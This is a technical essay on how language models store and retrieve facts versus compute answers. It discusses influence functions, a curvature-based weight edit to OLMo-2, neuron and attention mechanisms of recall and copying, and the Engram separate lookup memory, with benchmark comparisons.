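Influence functions estimate how much each training document affected a model's answer, without looking for particular neurons. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) computes these estimates using the corrected form of K-FAC that George and colleagues introduced. It studies two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, on factual questions and on simple mathematics such as finding the slope of a line.

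Each factual question drew mostly on its own set of documents, which often contained the answer. Math questions of the same type tended to draw on the same documents, which usually didn't contain the answer but often demonstrated the method, for example in a formula or in code. This is further evidence against the idea that models memorize answers to whole problems. It doesn't rule out a memorized table of digit sums, because documents that teach such a table would also influence the answers to many problems.

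Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that GPT-J was more accurate on arithmetic problems with numbers that appeared often in its training text. Memorized sums would produce this pattern, but so would a general method that uses each number's position on the circles, if the model had learned less precise positions for rare numbers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare sums whose individual numbers are equally common but which differ in how often the whole sum appears.

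### Whether mathematics counts as recall or reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared types of question instead of tracing individual sums. They studied models from four families, including OLMo-2 7B. For each layer, they averaged the last token's vector over questions that need reasoning and subtracted the average over questions that need memory. This difference is a direction in the model's activations, and a question's position along it should indicate whether the model is using reasoning or memory.

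Questions from GSM8K fell on the reasoning side, those from PopQA fell on the memory side, and programming problems fell near the boundary. Increasing the activations along this direction also improved the models' performance on reasoning tasks.

The curvature edit cut OLMo-2's accuracy on tests from both sides of this division, by 34% on GSM8K and 26% on PopQA. This conflicts with the division less than it seems to, for two reasons. The researchers had put GSM8K in the reasoning group before computing the direction, so GSM8K's position shows that the model represents the two groups differently, not that the model does arithmetic without lookup. They also measured each question just before the model began its answer, when it had read about the sheep but had not yet written any calculations.

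In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested the idea again on Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. The 400 questions were math problems from GSM8K and a harder test, and trivia questions of similar length from PopQA and TriviaQA. A single direction in the model's activations classified 99.75% of them correctly, but a classifier using only the words in the questions got 96% right. The direction may therefore largely reflect the different vocabulary of word problems and trivia questions.

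The direction also changed after reinforcement learning on GSM8K. In both the original model and the trained version, Nabi found a direction that separated the groups almost perfectly, but the two had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, where 1 would mean identical directions. Nabi didn't test whether the direction affects answers, so neither result contradicts the improvement that Hong and colleagues achieved by changing activations.

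A more relevant measurement for arithmetic would compare tokens within a single solution. Researchers could record the model's position along the direction just before it writes a calculated number and just before it copies a number from the question. The surrounding words would be similar, so a consistent difference would be better evidence of how the model calculates than a comparison between word problems and trivia.

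## Recalling a fact and reading it from the prompt

After the curvature edit, OLMo-2 7B kept 83% of its accuracy on TriviaQA when it answered from memory and 95% when the prompt included an article. The questions are much the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model reaches the answer.

### How a model completes "The capital of France is"

Much of what researchers know about recall comes from three studies. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP layer works like a memory made of keys and values. Each neuron has a key, which detects a pattern in the incoming vector, and a value, which is a fixed vector added to the model's running vector when the neuron fires. In 2022, Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, then restored some of the original activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. MLP activations at the subject's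 last token were especially important. In 2023, Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the sentence.

In "The capital of France is," recall begins at the word "France." Early MLP layers add information about the country, such as its continent, language and main cities, to that word's vector. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar step for athletes, in which early MLP layers use the tokens of a name to look up the person's sport.

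This step can't be specific to one question, because a language model processes text from left to right. In "France has its capital in," it processes "France" before "capital."

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example that shows the process layer by layer. An automatic method translates the vector for "Wales" in the text "Diana, Princess of Wales" into words. After the first two layers, the vector represents a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 it represents a royal title, at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 Diana herself.

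Recall ends at the word "is," where the model has to predict what comes next. Attention brings in the relation, "capital," and extracts the matching information from the vector for "France." Later MLP layers can raise the score of "Paris" further. Geva and colleagues found that, besides moving information, some attention heads store links between subjects and their attributes in their own weights.

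The edit changed nothing before layer 23, so it can't have erased what the early layers add at "France." In three late layers, it altered the keys, which are in the gate and up matrices and determine when each neuron fires. It left the values, which are in the down matrices, unchanged. This can still destroy a fact, because a fact is the link between a key and a value. But since the edit changed only late layers, the closed-book losses come from what those layers contribute to an answer after the model has identified the subject.

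If a classifier can already recover "Paris" from the model's activations after layer 22, the edit didn't remove it. This is harder to test for facts than for sums, because a classifier trained on every country could memorize the capitals itself. Researchers would have to train the classifier on some countries and test it on others.

### Copying an answer from the prompt

A model can copy a name it never saw in training, because its weights don't have to contain anything about the person. Suppose a text mentions "Lena Ortiz" and later says "Lena" again. One attention layer adds information to the vector for "Ortiz" showing that "Lena" came just before it. At the second "Lena," a later attention layer uses this information to find "Ortiz" and copy it. Answering a question from an article is harder, because the question and the article may use different words, but it also relies on attention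 to find the right passage.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* isolates copying in a two-layer transformer. Each training text is a string of characters that contains a trigger character several times. The trigger comes before a target character half the time and a generic character the other half. The target changes from text to text, while the generic character is the same in every text. The model can find the target only in the prompt, but it can store the generic character in its weights.

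After training, the second attention layer attended to places where the target followed the trigger, and not to those with the generic character. The second MLP had learned the generic character. Removing that MLP raised the model's predicted probability of the target from about 0.5 to about 0.98.

The researchers' analysis of a simplified model suggests why the MLP and attention divide the work this way. Early in training, an MLP can learn a fixed association from relatively few examples, while attention needs a number roughly proportional to the vocabulary size. By the time attention starts to learn, the MLP already predicts the generic character.

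This doesn't mean that MLPs hold all facts and attention does all reading. The same paper classifies factual recall as a form of reasoning, because recalling a fact involves combining a subject with a relation. When the researchers trimmed MLP weights in Pythia 1B, the probability of "Spain" after "Madrid is located in" rose from 7.9% to 30.0%, and the probability of "the" fell from 49.9% to 2.7%.

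The curvature edit might do the reverse. Predicting "the" after "in" is useful in many texts, so the directions that support it should have high average curvature, and the edit should keep them. If the edit weakens a rare fact but not the common words that compete with it, the edited OLMo-2 should give more generic answers to factual prompts. We could test this by examining its wrong answers.

### Many neurons, related meanings

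In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied how individual neurons contribute to facts. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

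In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron in layer 28 adds support for the answer "John" both when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron therefore supports an answer shared by unrelated subjects rather than storing one fact. It resembles the arithmetic neuron that favors results between 150 and 180. Weakening the layer 28 neuron would remove some of the support for "John" in both cases.

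Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers can support the same answer. Editing three layers would then remove only part of the support for a fact. That could explain why the edited OLMo-2 kept 74–86% of its closed-book accuracy even though it recited almost none of the memorized text.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found more specialized groups of neurons. They studied questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of MLP neurons carried out single steps, and adjusting them could change the model's answer. If the same neurons map many cities to their states, damaging them would impair recall of a whole category of facts without deleting any individual fact.

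Even a fact that depends on many neurons may need only a small share of the model's neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model each time it ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%.

The curvature edit keeps or discards output patterns rather than individual neurons. Each pattern can combine many of a layer's 11,008 neurons, so the edit may slightly change how strongly thousands of them fire. Researchers could list the neurons in layers 23 to 25 that support a particular answer, then measure how much the edit changed each one. If forgotten facts had lost much more of this support than surviving facts, the edit would have damaged the forgotten facts in particular.

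However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the stored information is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The curvature edit is a different kind of intervention, but it left every value vector in place, so the facts the model lost might also be recoverable.

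### Why a model has to store facts

Suppose we have a list of 200 countries and a list of their 200 capitals, but don't know which capital belongs to which country. There are 200! ways to pair them. If the pairing is arbitrary, specifying the right one takes

$$\log_2(200!)\approx 1{,}245\ \text{bits},$$

or about six bits per country. No amount of reasoning can reduce this number. With 400 countries, it would be about 2,886 bits. A rule for addition, by contrast, takes up the same space whether we use it for 100 sums or 8,100. This is the sense in which fact recall must involve lookup: the model needs more stored information for every new arbitrary fact.

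Real facts aren't completely arbitrary. For example, the capital of Mexico is Mexico City, and a surname often gives a clue to someone's nationality. A model can learn rules of thumb from such patterns, and the edit could damage those rules like any other rarely used skill. But most answers on a trivia test can't be worked out from rules of thumb.

A model can store facts without giving each one its own place. In a simple matrix memory, each subject has an input vector $v_i$ of length 1, each answer has an output vector $u_i$, and the matrix is the sum of all the links:

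$$W=\sum_i u_i v_i^\top .$$

Looking up subject $j$ gives

$$W v_j = u_j+\sum_{i\neq j}(v_i\cdot v_j)\,u_i .$$

The first term is the right answer. The second is interference from other facts, which disappears if all the subject vectors are at right angles to each other. The curvature edit ranks pairs of this form, $uv^\top$. If each subject had its own direction, and K-FAC found those directions, the edit could remove rare facts one at a time.

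But OLMo-2's vectors have 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 of them can be at right angles to each other. The model has surely learned about far more subjects than that, so the subjects' vectors must overlap, and removing one pair will weaken many facts a little. The edit can therefore disturb facts that it doesn't rank as rare, even if the model stores every fact as a simple link.

### How facts differ from recited passages

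Merullo and colleagues point out that "Paris is the capital of France" is memorized in one sense and general in another. It's a specific piece of information, but the model can use it in sentences that never appeared in training. A question about it can begin with France, Paris or a description of either. A recited passage, by contrast, has only one wording, which the model has to reproduce in order.

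Average curvature depends on how often the model uses what it has stored. Suppose a passage appears 100 times in the training text and a fact appears in 100,000 different sentences. If the model uses one shared link for all those sentences, and each use of the link or the passage has the same curvature, the fact's average curvature is 1,000 times higher than the passage's. We would then expect common facts to survive an edit that destroys recitation. The larger losses on rarer relations are consistent with this.

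If the model instead stores a separate link for each wording, a fact could survive in one form and fail in another. Asking the edited model for the same fact in ten different ways would help tell which is true. If the model failed every time, that would suggest the edit broke a shared link or the mechanism that retrieves it. Failing only on unusual wordings would suggest the edit broke one of several routes to the answer.

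The idea that a model looks up stored answers is more plausible for facts than for arithmetic. A model has to store facts, but it may not store answers to sums, since one small module can compute many of them.

### Whether open-book answers survived because attention did

The location explanation is that performance on open-book questions held up because these questions depend on attention, which the edit didn't change. The two-layer transformer supports this explanation, and so does the earlier finding that pruning MLP weights hurts closed-book recall more than pruning attention weights.

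However, damaging MLPs doesn't always harm the tasks that the curvature edit harmed. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* also reports GSM8K scores for Llama 3.1 8B after trimming its MLP weights. Accuracy fell only from 56.0% to 53.8% with the standard eight worked examples in the prompt, and rose from 44.7% to 46.1% with one example. This cut was probably milder than the curvature edit, so the result is evidence only against the idea that any cut to MLP weights ruins arithmetic.

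Open-book answers also have to pass through the edited layers. Since the two versions of TriviaQA have the same kind of answers, the edited model must still be able to produce most of the names it fails to recall. It seems to have lost some of what helps it produce those names when the prompt doesn't supply them.

The same loss of support for the right answer could affect the two tests very differently. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong one by 1 unit of log-odds without an article and by 5 units with one, because attention adds 4 units by copying. If the edit removes 1.5 units in both cases, the probability of the right answer, considering only these two answers, falls from 73% to 38% without the article but only from 99% to 97% with it. The model could therefore keep answering open-book questions correctly because copying gives it a wide margin, even if the edit damages both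 routes equally.

One could measure recall separately by using articles with false answers, like those in DisentQA. If an article claims that the capital of France is Lyon, any remaining preference for "Paris" has to come from the weights. A drop in that preference after the edit would show how much recall had weakened, even if the model didn't fail any questions.

The most direct test of the location explanation would be to apply the curvature edit to attention layers. K-FAC can score their weight matrices too, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same. If location explains the results, this edit should harm performance on open-book questions more than on closed-book ones. If closed-book recall failed first again, low curvature would be the better explanation, since attention heads also store some facts. Bernstein and colleagues edited attention in a small transformer and harmed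 its performance on both memorized and new tasks, but that model had no facts to recall or articles to read.

### A model with a separate lookup memory

In an ordinary model, researchers have to infer which weights do lookup. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by building a memory, called Engram, into a new model. At each token, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and uses a fixed formula to turn them into row numbers in large tables. It fetches those rows and joins them into a vector $e$. The model then compares this vector with its own current vector $h$ to compute a gate between 0 and 1:

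$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{norm}(h)\cdot\operatorname{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into that range, $d$ is the length of the vectors, and $W_K$ is a learned matrix. The model multiplies a second learned transformation of $e$ by $\alpha$ and, after further processing, adds the result to its running vector. If the fetched information doesn't fit the context, the gate can close. It opened most strongly at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way."

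The main model has 26.7 billion weights, 5.7 billion of them in the memory. After training, Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory's output and left everything else unchanged. The model retained 29–44% of its scores on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest at 29%, and 81–93% of its scores on reading comprehension.

This resembles the gap between closed-book and open-book questions in the edited OLMo-2, but here the researchers know what they removed. The row numbers depend only on the last few tokens, so fetching a row is lookup by design. A weight edit, by contrast, may remove stored links, general procedures and fine adjustments together.

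The experiment still exaggerates how much recall depends on a separate memory. The rest of the network was trained with that memory in place, and Cheng and colleagues warn that removing it only at test time could distort the results, especially on complex tasks. Without the memory, the model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score, which leaves about 15%. A much smaller model, with 4.1 billion weights and no such memory, scored 33.0% after training on the same text.

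That mismatch is also why the paper focuses on fact recall and reading, which it describes as the two extremes, and gives no retention figure for arithmetic in its discussion. DROP, one of its reading tests, offers a hint about arithmetic because many of its questions require counting or subtracting numbers from a passage. If this experiment included DROP, the model kept at least 81% of its score on that test after the memory was removed.

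Bare sums would be a better test. Written without spaces, 47+38 may be only three tokens long, so the memory could store its answer in a single row. If the model still added correctly with the memory turned off, it would have learned to calculate even though it could have looked up the answers.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a model of the same total size without Engram. It used the weights that would have gone to Engram for 17 more experts in its MLP layers. A third model had a larger memory of 18.5 billion weights.

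| Test | No memory | 5.7 billion weights in memory | 18.5 billion weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| GSM8K | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| DROP | 55.7% | 59.0% | 60.7% |

The model without a separate memory did almost as well on trivia, so ordinary weights can store these facts too. The switch-off test shows where one particular model stores its facts, and that location can differ between models.

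In models of equal size, Engram's memory raised scores slightly more on mathematics than on trivia, and most on BIG-Bench Hard. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers no longer needing several steps to recognize names and common phrases. By one measure of similarity, layer 5 of the model with Engram most resembled layer 12 of the model without it. In a smaller model, a single memory worked best at the second of 12 layers and was less useful in later ones. This agrees with the evidence that ordinary models recognize a subject early, well before the layers that the curvature edit changed.

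In smaller trial models with total size held fixed, the best results came from moving 20–25% of the spare weights from experts to the memory. Moving much more made the models worse, because they lost too much of their capacity to compute answers from context.
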